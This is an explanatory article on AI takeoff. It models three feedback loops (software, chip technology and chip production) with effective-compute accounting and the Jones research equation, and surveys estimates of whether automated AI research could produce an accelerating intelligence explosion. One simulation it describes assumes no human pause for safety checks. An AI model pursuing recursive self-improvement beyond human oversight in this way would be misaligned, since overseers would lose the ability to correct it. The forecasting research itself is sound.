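# Software, chip technology and chip production: three feedback loops in AI takeoff

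## What are the three loops, and what does each one improve?

AI takeoff is a hypothetical transition in which AI systems take over AI development from people, and progress speeds up as they do. If years of advances happened in months or less, researchers would call it an intelligence explosion. Both would be driven by a feedback loop in which AI does some of the work of improving AI, the improved AI does that work better or faster, and the cycle repeats. That work includes inventing training algorithms, designing chips, and building and running the factories that make them. A system that excels at algorithms may be little help in building a factory, and a better algorithm improves AI much sooner than a new factory does.

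### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an intelligence explosion would follow. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) spells out the repetition that Good left implicit. The first system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is more capable than the last at intellectual work, including AI research.

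Good did not specify what makes a machine better. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and probably to be "ultraparallel", so he counted the hardware as part of the design. A successor could be better because it ran a better program on the same circuits, had better circuits, or had more of them. The argument requires only that some improvement feeds into the next design, so it covers all three cases but doesn't show how fast or how far any of them would go. Later writers modelled different improvements. Ord points out that in the equations of Ray Solomonoff (1985) and Hans Moravec (1999 and 2003), AI labour speeds up Moore's law, the trend towards more transistors on each chip. Several recent models use the same mathematics, but in them AI labour speeds up gains in the computational efficiency of AI.

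### Software, chip technology, chip production

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper published by the research organisation Forethought.

In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training methods and data, which yields better AI on the same chips. Suppose an AI system finds a change to a training algorithm that halves the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. The developer can then train a more capable model at the same cost and use that model to find the next improvement. AI has been making small contributions of this sort for some years. Ord lists AI that found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks (2016) and AI that designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices (2022). Forethought defines software improvements broadly, including synthetic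 data, improvements to a model after its main training run, and better ways of using extra computation while a model works on an answer.

In the chip-technology loop, AI improves chip designs, manufacturing processes and factory equipment, so each new chip does more or costs less, and better AI then runs on the better chips. These improvements include new process nodes, which are manufacturing generations that pack more transistors into the same area. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Nvidia's recent GB300 accelerator (a chip specialised for AI arithmetic) costs about 5.5 times the 2016 launch price of the company's P100 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Human engineers led that work, and the loop closes once AI does the engineering. Forethought's central case is the automation of all the cognitive work in the research departments of Nvidia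 (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds the machines that print their patterns).

In the chip-production loop, AI and eventually robots increase the number of chips. The simplest example is building another fab, a chip factory, that makes an existing chip with an existing process. Forethought imagines robots that mine the raw materials, transport them, build the fabs and operate them. The extra chips train better AI, which designs better robots, which build more fabs. "Fab" here is shorthand for a whole supply chain. In a March 2026 item listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Venkat Somala found that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory were the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025, rather than the logic dies that do the computing. Another logic-die fab alone would therefore have added few finished accelerators that year.

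### Effective compute and its three factors

To compare the loops one needs a common scale, and the literature mostly uses effective compute: physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Anson Ho explains the idea in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay of February 2026. If better software reaches the same capability with half the training computation, the developer in effect has twice the computing budget. Splitting the physical part in two gives an accounting identity:

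effective compute = software efficiency × computation per chip × number of chips

To a first approximation, each loop increases one factor of effective compute. The factors multiply, so their growth rates do too. If software efficiency grows 3-fold a year, computation per chip 1.4-fold and the number of chips 2.4-fold, effective compute grows 3 × 1.4 × 2.4, or about 10-fold. Measured in logarithms, software accounts for a little under half of that growth, the number of chips for about 38% and computation per chip for about 15%. Forethought also uses a ten-fold figure, taken from Epoch AI, for recent annual growth.

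Those are round numbers for illustration. The real figures are less tidy, and the one for software is by far the least certain. Ho's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and the published estimates he collected run from about 1.1 to 300. In one of his examples, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although the two took the same amount of computation to train. From comparisons like that, he estimates a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3-fold from the fall in the price of running open models, after dividing out the fall in hardware prices. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives estimates that are higher than those of earlier work but broadly consistent with them. So 3 is a defensible figure for software, on the cautious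 side.

The data for chips are better. Epoch AI has split the growth of large training runs since 2018 into performance per chip (1.41-fold a year), number of chips (1.69-fold) and training time (1.53-fold). The illustrative 1.4 for computation per chip fits these data well, but the illustrative 2.4 for the number of chips is too high. It is close to the product of the growth in chips and training time, and the identity's third factor includes only the number of chips.

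Sales figures support this. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (last updated November 2026) reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. This growth reflects both better chips and more chips. Dividing 2.5 by 1.41 suggests that the number of chips grows about 1.8-fold a year. This estimate is rough because the two series cover different years and different hardware.

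Both factors rose between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of TPUs, Google's own accelerators, that Broadcom shipped grew about 65%, while the computing power shipped doubled, according to an entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The average chip shipped must therefore have become about 21% more powerful.

Epoch AI's newest figure for chip technology measures performance per dollar, which has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Unlike performance per chip, this measure stays the same when a chip doubles in both speed and price, and it rises when an unchanged chip becomes cheaper to make. Epoch AI's quarterly data show that buyers spent about $120 billion on AI chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. The average dollar also bought 91% more performance in 2025, so the total computing power sold roughly tripled.

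The dashboard shows the training compute of frontier language models growing 5-fold a year since 2020. Multiplying that by Ho's estimate of 10-fold a year for software gives 50-fold annual growth in the effective compute of the largest training runs. The ends of his interval give a range of 10-fold to 250-fold. Nearly all of that spread comes from the software factor, which also matters most for the fastest loop. These rates reflect what people achieved with growing budgets and, until recently, modest help from AI, so they don't measure the strength of any loop.

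The identity simplifies reality in two further ways. First, it treats software efficiency as a single number, although algorithmic gains often grow with the amount of computation used. Ho reports an experiment from the paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that compared the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> operations of training and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Adding chips can therefore raise measured software efficiency even if nobody has invented anything. Second, computation per chip is hard to measure, because a count of peak operations can miss much of what makes hardware useful. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which the chips' raw 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

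### How a training run can grow without any loop

A training run can also get bigger for reasons unrelated to AI improving AI. The developer can spend more, train for longer, or give the run a larger share of the chips it already has.

Training runs can grow through higher spending, longer training and a larger share of the available chips. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. Longer training has contributed about a third of the total scale-up since 2018, but Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, a limit that frontier developers would reach around 2027 on current trends. Epoch AI also argues that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, and its researchers Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu have found that final training runs account for only a minority of companies' spending on computation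 for research and development. A developer could therefore make one run several times larger by moving chips from other work.

Longer runs and larger shares are not loops because a better AI does not make the next increase easier, and both have limits, since a share cannot pass 100%. Spending is harder to classify. If a company outbids another for a fixed supply of chips, the world has no more chips than before. If its orders persuade manufacturers to build fabs, chip production rises, and if the money came from AI, AI revenue feeds back into chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate, economic feedback loop in which higher output finances further research, alongside a technological loop that runs between fields of research. A forecaster who sees training compute rise 5-fold in a year therefore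 cannot infer the strength of the chip loops from that number, because some of the rise may come from longer runs, larger shares or higher spending.

### Which chips a gain reaches

Software can be copied at almost no cost, so an improvement applies to every chip that can run it. Better chip technology improves only chips that haven't been made yet. More production adds more chips of the same kind without improving existing ones.

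If a world has 100 identical chips, each supplying one unit of effective compute, and its factories deliver 50 more chips a year, it will have 150 units after a year with no improvement. If software efficiency doubles on the first day, the total rises to 200 units immediately and 300 by the end of the year. If chip designers double the computation per chip, the total doesn't change on the first day. By the end of the year it is 200, with 100 units from the old chips and 100 from the 50 new ones. Doubling the factories' output also gives 200 units, from 100 old chips and 100 new ones. All three improvements together give 600 units by the end of the year.

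A better training algorithm helps only after someone has trained a model with it, which currently takes about three months, but nobody has to replace any hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for concentrating on software, one of which is that developers can put an improved system back to work on research almost immediately, while hardware gains typically require years of manufacturing and construction.

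The slower spread of chip technology is visible in the purchase data. The performance per dollar of purchased chips rose only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, came to dominate spending. In the last quarter of 2024, Blackwell's GB200 gave nearly twice the performance per dollar of the older H100 line, but buyers still spent $19.6 billion on the older chips and $7.7 billion on the GB200. By the end of 2025, purchases of the H100 line had fallen to $0.6 billion a quarter, though the H100-line chips already in data centres were no faster than before.

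### Three intelligence explosions and their likely order

Forethought uses the loops to define three kinds of intelligence explosion, which differ in what AI has to improve before progress becomes rapid and keeps accelerating. In a software intelligence explosion, AI-driven improvements in software alone are enough. An AI-technology intelligence explosion requires AI-driven improvements in both software and chip technology. A full-stack intelligence explosion requires AI-driven improvements in software, chip technology and chip production.

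The definitions are cumulative because the earlier loops should still be running when the later ones start. Each definition specifies which loops are enough to sustain accelerating progress, so a software intelligence explosion can happen while companies continue to buy more chips. If the software loop is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself (roughly, if doubling the research effort less than doubles the technology), software and chip technology together might still sustain it, or all three loops might.

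AI is expected to automate software research first, then chip technology research, then chip production. Software research is entirely digital, and AI companies can generate the data they need to automate it and observe their own staff doing it. The software loop also has the shortest delay, so anyone who wants fast progress has the most to gain from it. Chip research is also mostly thinking and designing, but its tasks are more varied, researchers have to test their ideas in physical experiments, and much of the know-how passes from master to apprentice inside firms that are not AI companies. Chip production adds manual work along the whole supply chain, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress.

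Chan and colleagues give similar reasons for expecting companies to automate AI research before most other work, though Davidson is an author of both papers, so the agreement counts for less. Company reports offer some independent support. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. OpenAI reports using AI assistance in practically every part of the company. This evidence is self-reported, and writing code is only part of research, but it fits the prediction that software comes first.

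The predicted order applies to full automation, and partial feedback has not followed it. Better computers have long run better chip-design tools, as Chan and colleagues mention, so a weak chip-technology loop existed well before language models did. Improvements also won't arrive strictly one loop at a time. A developer in a hurry would use up the quick improvements first, whichever loop they belong to, and Forethought expects a new chip design that doesn't require refitting the fab to come well before slower hardware work.

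### Are there exactly three?

In an appendix, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call the choice of three loops "natural but somewhat arbitrary" and show how each could be divided further.

Chip technology is the easiest of the three loops to subdivide by how quickly improvements take effect. When Nvidia finishes a design, a fab can often start making the chip straight away. When ASML improves its extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, someone must build the new machines and install them in fabs before any chips benefit. The delay makes ASML's research as similar to building a fab as to designing a chip, and basic materials science can take even longer to reach a product. Some software improvements are slow too. An algorithm that works well only on a new kind of chip isn't useful until that chip is available. Training data from physical experiments can be collected only as fast as the experiments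 are run, and Chan and colleagues expect this to matter in fields such as biology, where AI cannot check its own answers as quickly as it can in mathematics or programming. Within chip production, automating the final assembly of a fab would bring benefits long before automating the machines used to make the fab's equipment.

Forethought has two replies to the worry that each loop can move only as fast as its slowest part. One is that AI will automate the quick parts first, and the resulting progress will help shorten the slow ones. The other is that the slow parts seem to contribute little, since new training runs matter more to software than experimental data does, and chip design and lithography matter more to chips than materials science does. The second reply is a judgement about recent history and may not hold in future. If software came to depend on data from the physical world, part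 of the software loop would slow to a pace closer to that of hardware.

Manufacturing cost is a more serious difficulty because it could be counted in either of two loops. If AI found a way to make today's chip for half the price, the definitions would class that as chip technology. In the identity, however, computation per chip would stay the same, and the improvement would appear as more chips for the same money. Forethought's estimate of how far chip technology can go is based on computation per unit of energy, although for now the price of chips constrains buyers more than the price of electricity does. The estimate would therefore miss a large fall in manufacturing cost, which would look like growth in production. The total is the same either way, but the split between the two loops changes, so anyone comparing their strength has to specify which loop includes cheaper manufacturing.

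The boundary of the chip production loop is just as unclear. More chips require more electricity, buildings and nearly every other input, and beyond some scale a full-stack explosion would be hard to distinguish from rapid growth across the whole economy.

Other sources divide the subject differently. Chan and colleagues use two categories, software and hardware, with hardware covering both the quality and the quantity of chips. *Will AI transform economic growth?*, a podcast episode about the 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, also describes three loops, but they are software quality, hardware quality and general technological progress, with chip production left out. "Three feedback loops" can therefore refer to different sets even in two works that share Davidson as an author.

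## When does a loop make progress accelerate?

A feedback loop makes progress accelerate only if each improvement speeds up research by more than the remaining problems get harder. If the problems get harder by a larger margin, progress slows down even though better AI is still helping with research. So one has to compare these two effects for each of the three loops.

### Speed-up, steady growth and acceleration

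Progress would probably get faster as soon as AI took over the research, because there would be far more researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) predicts that developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. It treats any further acceleration as a separate question. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) also distinguishes the initial speed-up from later acceleration, and both from the level at which progress finally stops.

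In a one-time speed-up, AI multiplies the pace of research by some factor and then speeds it up no further. A coding assistant that tripled every researcher's output and never improved would have this effect. In steady exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, which may be much shorter than it was before AI. Ord gives the example of compressing the human timetable ten-fold, so that a decade of progress arrives every year but the curve keeps its shape. He thinks this alone could be dangerously fast. Acceleration means that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

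World population is the standard historical example of acceleration. In the figures that Davidson and colleagues use, it took 1,100 years to double from about 200 million in the year 0. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people meant more farmers and more people with ideas about farming, so food production grew faster than the population. Each later doubling took between 21% and 67% as long as the one before, whereas the simplest models assume a constant percentage.

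The same paper explains the threshold with a numerical example. Suppose 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and people reinvest 10% of that output, or 2 units, so inputs grow by 1%. Once inputs have doubled to 400, growing by another 1% takes 4 units, which requires an output of 40 at the same reinvestment rate. Growth therefore stays at 1% if output has also doubled, rises to 1.25% if output has reached 50, and falls to 0.75% if output has reached only 30.

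### The Jones equation

Most recent models of AI feedback start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research improves technology:

dA/dt = δ × L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>

A is the level of the technology, and dA/dt is how much it improves per unit of time. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ sets the parallelization penalty. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, while at λ = 0.6 it raises the rate only 1.5 times, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β measures diminishing returns, or how quickly improvements get harder to find as the technology advances.

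Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate of A = δ × L<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>

A technology's growth rate rises with research labour and falls as the technology advances. With β = 0.5 and a constant workforce, each doubling of the technology cuts its growth rate by 29%, so steady growth requires a growing workforce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to sustain stable growth.

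The equation also determines how much more effort a field needs to keep its growth rate constant. L<sup>λ</sup> must grow as fast as A<sup>β</sup>, so if L doubles every year, A doubles λ/β times a year. This ratio is r, the returns to research, which is the number of times a technology doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. The definition uses cumulative effort because technology builds on all earlier work, so doubling the number of researchers does not immediately double the technology.

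The never-improving coding assistant is a one-time speed-up in this model. With λ = 0.35 and β = 0.5, so that r = 0.7, and a human workforce growing at a steady rate, tripling everyone's productivity immediately raises the technology's growth rate by 47%. Problems then get harder sooner than they otherwise would, and the growth rate gradually returns to its old value. The technology ends up, and stays, about 2.2 times as good as it would have been without the assistant.

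### AI as the research workforce

A loop closes when the technology supplies its own researchers. For software, let A be computational efficiency and let C be a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Substituting this into the Jones equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

and dividing by A again gives

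growth rate of A = δ × C<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>λ−β</sup>

A single loop makes progress accelerate if λ > β, or r > 1. The growth rate then rises as A rises, even with no growth in people or chips. If λ = β, growth is exponential, and if λ < β, growth slows.

Papers define r differently. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, while Davidson and his co-authors use it for λ/β. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but other values are not comparable. A loop with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.2 has an r of 1.4 under Ord's definition and 3 under the ratio definition.

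Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ−β</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the last. The table shows this for three made-up loops, with times in multiples of the first doubling time.

| λ | β | r = λ/β | Ord's exponent | Each doubling, relative to the last | Ten doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 111% | 16.7 | no limit |
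| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 93% | 7.5 | 14.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.4 | 76% | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The last column is the sum of an infinite series. At r = 1.2, the doublings together take 1 + 0.93 + 0.87 + … times as long as the first, which adds up to about 15. If the first doubling took a year, infinitely many doublings would happen in about 15 years in the model. At r = 3, they would take only about four years. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 11% longer than the last, so the total grows without limit.

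The column for ten doublings, a 1,024-fold improvement, is the more useful one for realistic scenarios. A loop growing at a constant rate would take ten times the length of its first doubling to get there. At r = 1.2 the loop takes about a quarter less time, which is noticeable but hardly an explosion. In the equation, the technology never stops improving even below the threshold, where Cunningham and colleagues describe growth as "fizzling out". At r = 0.7 it still improves a thousand-fold in 16.7 times the length of its first doubling.

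Two loops with the same r can accelerate at different rates, because the ratio of λ to β determines only whether a loop accelerates, while how sharply it does so depends on the difference between them. Halving both exponents in the middle row, to λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, leaves r at 1.2. But each doubling then takes 97% as long as the last instead of 93%, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 29 times as long as the first doubling instead of 15.

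### Faster growth from a loop below the threshold

In the model with fixed chips, growth is exponential only if r is exactly 1, which would be a coincidence. Steady growth is much easier to get if something outside the loop keeps growing. Suppose r = 0.7 and the number of chips doubles every year for reasons unrelated to AI's own progress. If the researchers were humans and their number also doubled every year, software would double 0.7 times a year, a 1.6-fold improvement. If the researchers are instead AIs running on those chips, the workforce grows with both the chips and the software. Software growth then settles at r/(1 − r) doublings for each doubling of chips, which is 2.3 doublings a year, or a 5-fold improvement.

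The loop has more than tripled the number of doublings a year, but it could never sustain acceleration by itself, and progress would slow if the supply of chips stopped growing. Still, the growth rate would rise year after year during the transition from the old rate to the higher one, and an observer could easily mistake this for the start of an explosion.

### How quickly the first doubling comes

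The value of r contains no information about calendar time. The length of the first doubling depends on how many AI researchers the chips can run (C), how productive each one is (δ) and how difficult the field is at the outset (the starting level of A), none of which is included in r.

Using the exponents in the table, a loop with r = 0.7 whose first doubling takes three months reaches a thousand-fold improvement after a little over four years, even though it cannot accelerate. A loop with r = 3 whose first doubling takes two years accelerates strongly but needs nearly eight years to improve as much, and it overtakes the first loop only after both have doubled more than 14 times. Estimates of r tend to be much higher for chip technology than for software, but the length of the first doubling is one reason why this doesn't mean that hardware will improve faster.

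*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) makes the point more generally, using a model that allows for a delay between an improvement and its effect on research. Burtsev defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the number of new infections that each case of a disease causes. It compares the research productivity that an improvement adds with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. The number equals λ/β if we write the Jones equation in terms of the logarithm of A and ignore losses in the research pipeline. In Burtsev's basic model, more computing power, money or human effort speeds up progress but doesn't move the loop across the threshold.

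Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of a self-sustaining loop. A loop can also cross the threshold before anyone notices, as Burtsev also concludes. At r = 1.2, with the exponents in the table, the growth rate has risen only 23% by the time software is eight times as efficient (three doublings). The data are too uncertain to reveal a change that small, since the ends of Anson Ho's interval for annual software progress, 2-fold and 50-fold, differ by a factor of more than five in doublings per year.

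### Gains that never reach the research

The condition r > 1 assumes that doubling the efficiency of AI doubles the total research effort. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, progress accelerates when the product of three terms exceeds 1: the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capabilities rise by 1%, the percentage by which capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, and r. In the simple model, the first two terms multiply to 1, so the condition reduces to r > 1.

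In practice their product could be well below 1. Research needs experiments as well as researchers, and if the stock of chips is fixed, extra AI workers may have to wait for computing time to test their ideas. If doubling efficiency raised total research effort only 1.6-fold, the product would be 0.68. Multiplying by 0.68 would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.81, too low for the loop to accelerate, and an r of 3 to 2.0, still well above the threshold of 1. Burtsev accounts for similar losses with a factor for the share of each gain that survives the development pipeline. Slow human review, failed evaluations and a shortage of experimental capacity all reduce that share, and a loop with r = 1.2 stops accelerating if it loses more than about 17% of its gains.

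The product could also be larger than 1. Better algorithms can make AI systems more capable as well as cheaper to run, and a more capable researcher may be worth many copies of a mediocre one. Ord therefore describes the efficiency model as closer to a "labour explosion" than an intelligence explosion, and as a rough lower bound. Davidson and colleagues try to include capability by counting any improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling running efficiency would. That definition is right for the purpose, but such doublings are hard to measure because somebody has to judge how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth.

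### Why acceleration ends

The Jones equation with constant exponents has no ceiling. Ord notes that its diminishing returns alone can never halt progress, so a plateau must come from something the equation leaves out. The obvious candidate is a change in λ and β. Researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, and the remaining gains become rarer and smaller as a technology approaches some limit, so β rises and r falls. Davidson and colleagues conclude that accelerating growth is always one part of an S-curve, which steepens, straightens and finally flattens.

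In Burtsev's simple version, today's capability is 0, the limit of the current research paradigm is 1, and the difficulty of further progress is inversely proportional to the distance that remains. With his illustrative settings, the difficulty is 2 at the start, 3 a third of the way up and 4 at the halfway point. If the strength of the feedback stays at 3, the reproduction number starts at 1.5, falls to 1 a third of the way up and reaches 0.75 at the halfway point. A new architecture or a scientific breakthrough could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration.

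If the loop has no long delay, the growth rate peaks when r falls to 1. Much of the total improvement may still come after that peak.

A loop can also stop much earlier if AI helps with only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" and describe a training process with two necessary steps, only one of which AI can improve. If each step uses half the computation and AI makes one a thousand times as efficient, the total computation falls by almost half and can barely fall further until someone improves the other step. Some components are already close to their limit. For example, low-level code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. During a spurt, the growth rate can rise just as it would under self-sustaining acceleration, so a few quarters of data would not be enough to tell the two apart.

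### Acceleration without a singularity

In the power-law model, any loop with r above 1 reaches infinity at a finite date, called a singularity. Researchers take this as a sign that the model must fail before that date, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. He also shows that the link between acceleration and singularity comes from the power law.

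His example is the equation dA/dt = A × log(A). The growth rate is log(A), which rises without limit as A rises, so growth is faster than any exponential. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, but the percentage reduction gets smaller. Starting from A = 2, the second doubling takes 58% as long as the first, the third 42% and the tenth 14%. These times shrink roughly like the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, whose sum grows without limit, so A is finite at every date even though it grows as an exponential of an exponential.

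The loop at r = 1.2 does have a singularity, but its second doubling takes 93% as long as its first, so at first it seems to accelerate much less than Ord's loop. If both loops start with a doubling of the same length, Ord's will have doubled about 31,000 times by the date at which the other becomes infinite. No physical technology could double that often, so over any range that matters, Ord's loop grows faster even though it has no singularity.

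Ord thinks the equation could describe a real process. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another's work, their total contribution is A × log(A). He concedes that the case is narrow, since almost any duplication of effort or depletion of easy ideas would invalidate it. The equation becomes much more relevant once we account for the time each cycle of a loop takes, because a loop with a minimum cycle time can accelerate but cannot reach a singularity.

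Cunningham and colleagues define an "intelligence explosion" as capabilities going to infinity in finite time (a singularity), and they call the weaker condition "self-sustaining acceleration". Forethought's definition doesn't require a singularity. Proving a singularity impossible would therefore rule out an intelligence explosion only in the first sense.

Whether progress accelerates can depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord points out that chess computers' standard Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which the same progress is exponential. Switching from a quantity to its logarithm doesn't remove a singularity, though, since if the quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm. Some other changes of scale do remove it. For example, if an AI system's average time between errors went to infinity, its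 reliability on the tasks in question would only reach 100%.

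## Can software improve itself faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips?

If the software loop can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, a developer that already has enough chips could make years' worth of progress without waiting for new fabs. The loop accelerates only if r is above 1, and published estimates of r for software fall on both sides of 1.

### Estimating r from past progress

Researchers estimate r from historical data by dividing the growth rate of some kind of software's efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it, with both rates measured in doublings per year. If efficiency doubles every year while research effort doubles every two years, r is 2. If efficiency instead doubles every three years, r is 0.67. Cunningham and colleagues show that this calculation is exact only while efficiency grows at a steady rate. They think growth has been roughly steady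 in the past, but they don't expect it to stay steady if AI pushes progress off its trend.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this method in the Forethought paper on automating AI research, measuring effort by the number of human researchers in a field. They drew heavily on 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI.

| Field | What the data track | r | Efficiency gain when cumulative effort doubles |
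|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Computation needed to train a program that recognises objects in a standard set of photographs | 1.4 | 2.6-fold |
| Computer chess | Playing strength of chess programs for a given amount of computation | 0.8 | 1.7-fold |
| Linear programming | Speed of programs that find the best plan under fixed constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule | 1.1 | 2.1-fold |
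| Problem solvers | Speed of general-purpose programs for solving logical puzzles | 3.5 | 11-fold |

ImageNet is the closest of these to today's AI, because progress there came from better ways of training neural networks. The estimates range from 0.8 to 3.5, so a figure for one kind of software may not apply to another. For AI software as a whole, Eth and Davidson estimate that r is between 0.5 and 2, and more likely above 1 than below it.

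Data on language models don't narrow the range much. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training efficiency has improved about 3-fold a year while the staff of frontier laboratories has grown 2- to 3-fold, which gives an r of 1.0 to 1.6. If software improves 10-fold a year, as Anson Ho estimates, and staff grow 3-fold, r is 2.1. Across Ho's interval, r ranges from 0.6 to 3.6. Uncertainty about the rate of software progress alone can therefore put r on either side of the threshold.

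Counting only researchers also credits them with progress that depended on chips. Suppose efficiency triples every year, the number of researchers doubles, the computing power for experiments triples, and researchers and computing power contribute equally. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of headcount alone gives an r of 1.6. Dividing it by the average growth rate of the two inputs gives 1.2. If the supply of chips stops growing, only the researchers' half of the effort can respond to better software, so the r that matters for the loop is 0.6.

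### What an r of 1.2 would mean

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden adjust the historical estimates for this problem. They lower r because extra researchers add less when the number of chips for experiments is fixed, and they raise it because AI researchers would become smarter as well as more numerous. Their median estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and they estimate about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate.

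The simulation begins when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company gets no more chips, and nobody pauses the work to check its safety or understand what the AI has done. Software progress first jumps to between 2 and 32 times its 2020–2024 pace, with a median of 8. It then speeds up or slows down depending on r, which falls towards zero as software approaches its limits.

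| AI progress from software alone | Probability that it takes a year or less | Probability that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A year of AI progress here means a 10-fold increase in effective compute, the recent annual gain from chips and software together. Davidson and Houlden assume that software supplied half of that progress, so three years of AI progress equals six years of software progress.

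The three-year result depends more on the initial jump in pace than on r. On these assumptions, software efficiency has recently doubled about every seven months. At 8 times that pace, it doubles every 27 days, and the ten doublings that make up three years of progress take nine months if the pace then stays constant. With the exponents from the table in the previous section, those ten doublings take about seven months at r = 1.2 and fifteen months at r = 0.7.

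Ten years' worth of progress takes 33 doublings, and the time they take depends heavily on r. If there is no ceiling, they take about a year at r = 1.2, two and a half years at r = 1, and 21 years at r = 0.7.

Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more skeptical of a software explosion and doubt that it would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. *AI 2027* forecasts a faster explosion than Davidson and Houlden do, and their model gives only about a 20% chance of anything quicker than that scenario's median.

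### Experiments need chips

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that research needs experiments, and software can't create the chips to run them on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments accounted for 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

How much a fixed stock of chips slows software progress depends on whether researchers and chips are substitutes or complements. Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and enough chips for ten experiments a week, and AI raises the number of researchers to a thousand. If every idea needs its own experiment, researchers and chips are perfect complements, so the laboratory still tests ten ideas a week and the 990 extra researchers add nothing. But if researchers can work out in advance which ideas will fail, the two are at least partly substitutes, and the extra researchers help.

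Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 for perfect complements and infinite for perfect substitutes. The table shows how total research effort changes when the number of researchers rises 100-fold and the stock of chips stays fixed, if the two inputs start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the researchers | Limit with unlimited researchers |
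|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| Infinite | 50.5 times | no limit |

If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on research effort, and the loop must eventually stall however high r was at the start. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1, so in their model the shortage of chips reduces r by a constant factor but does not cap research effort. They acknowledge that their results depend heavily on this assumption.

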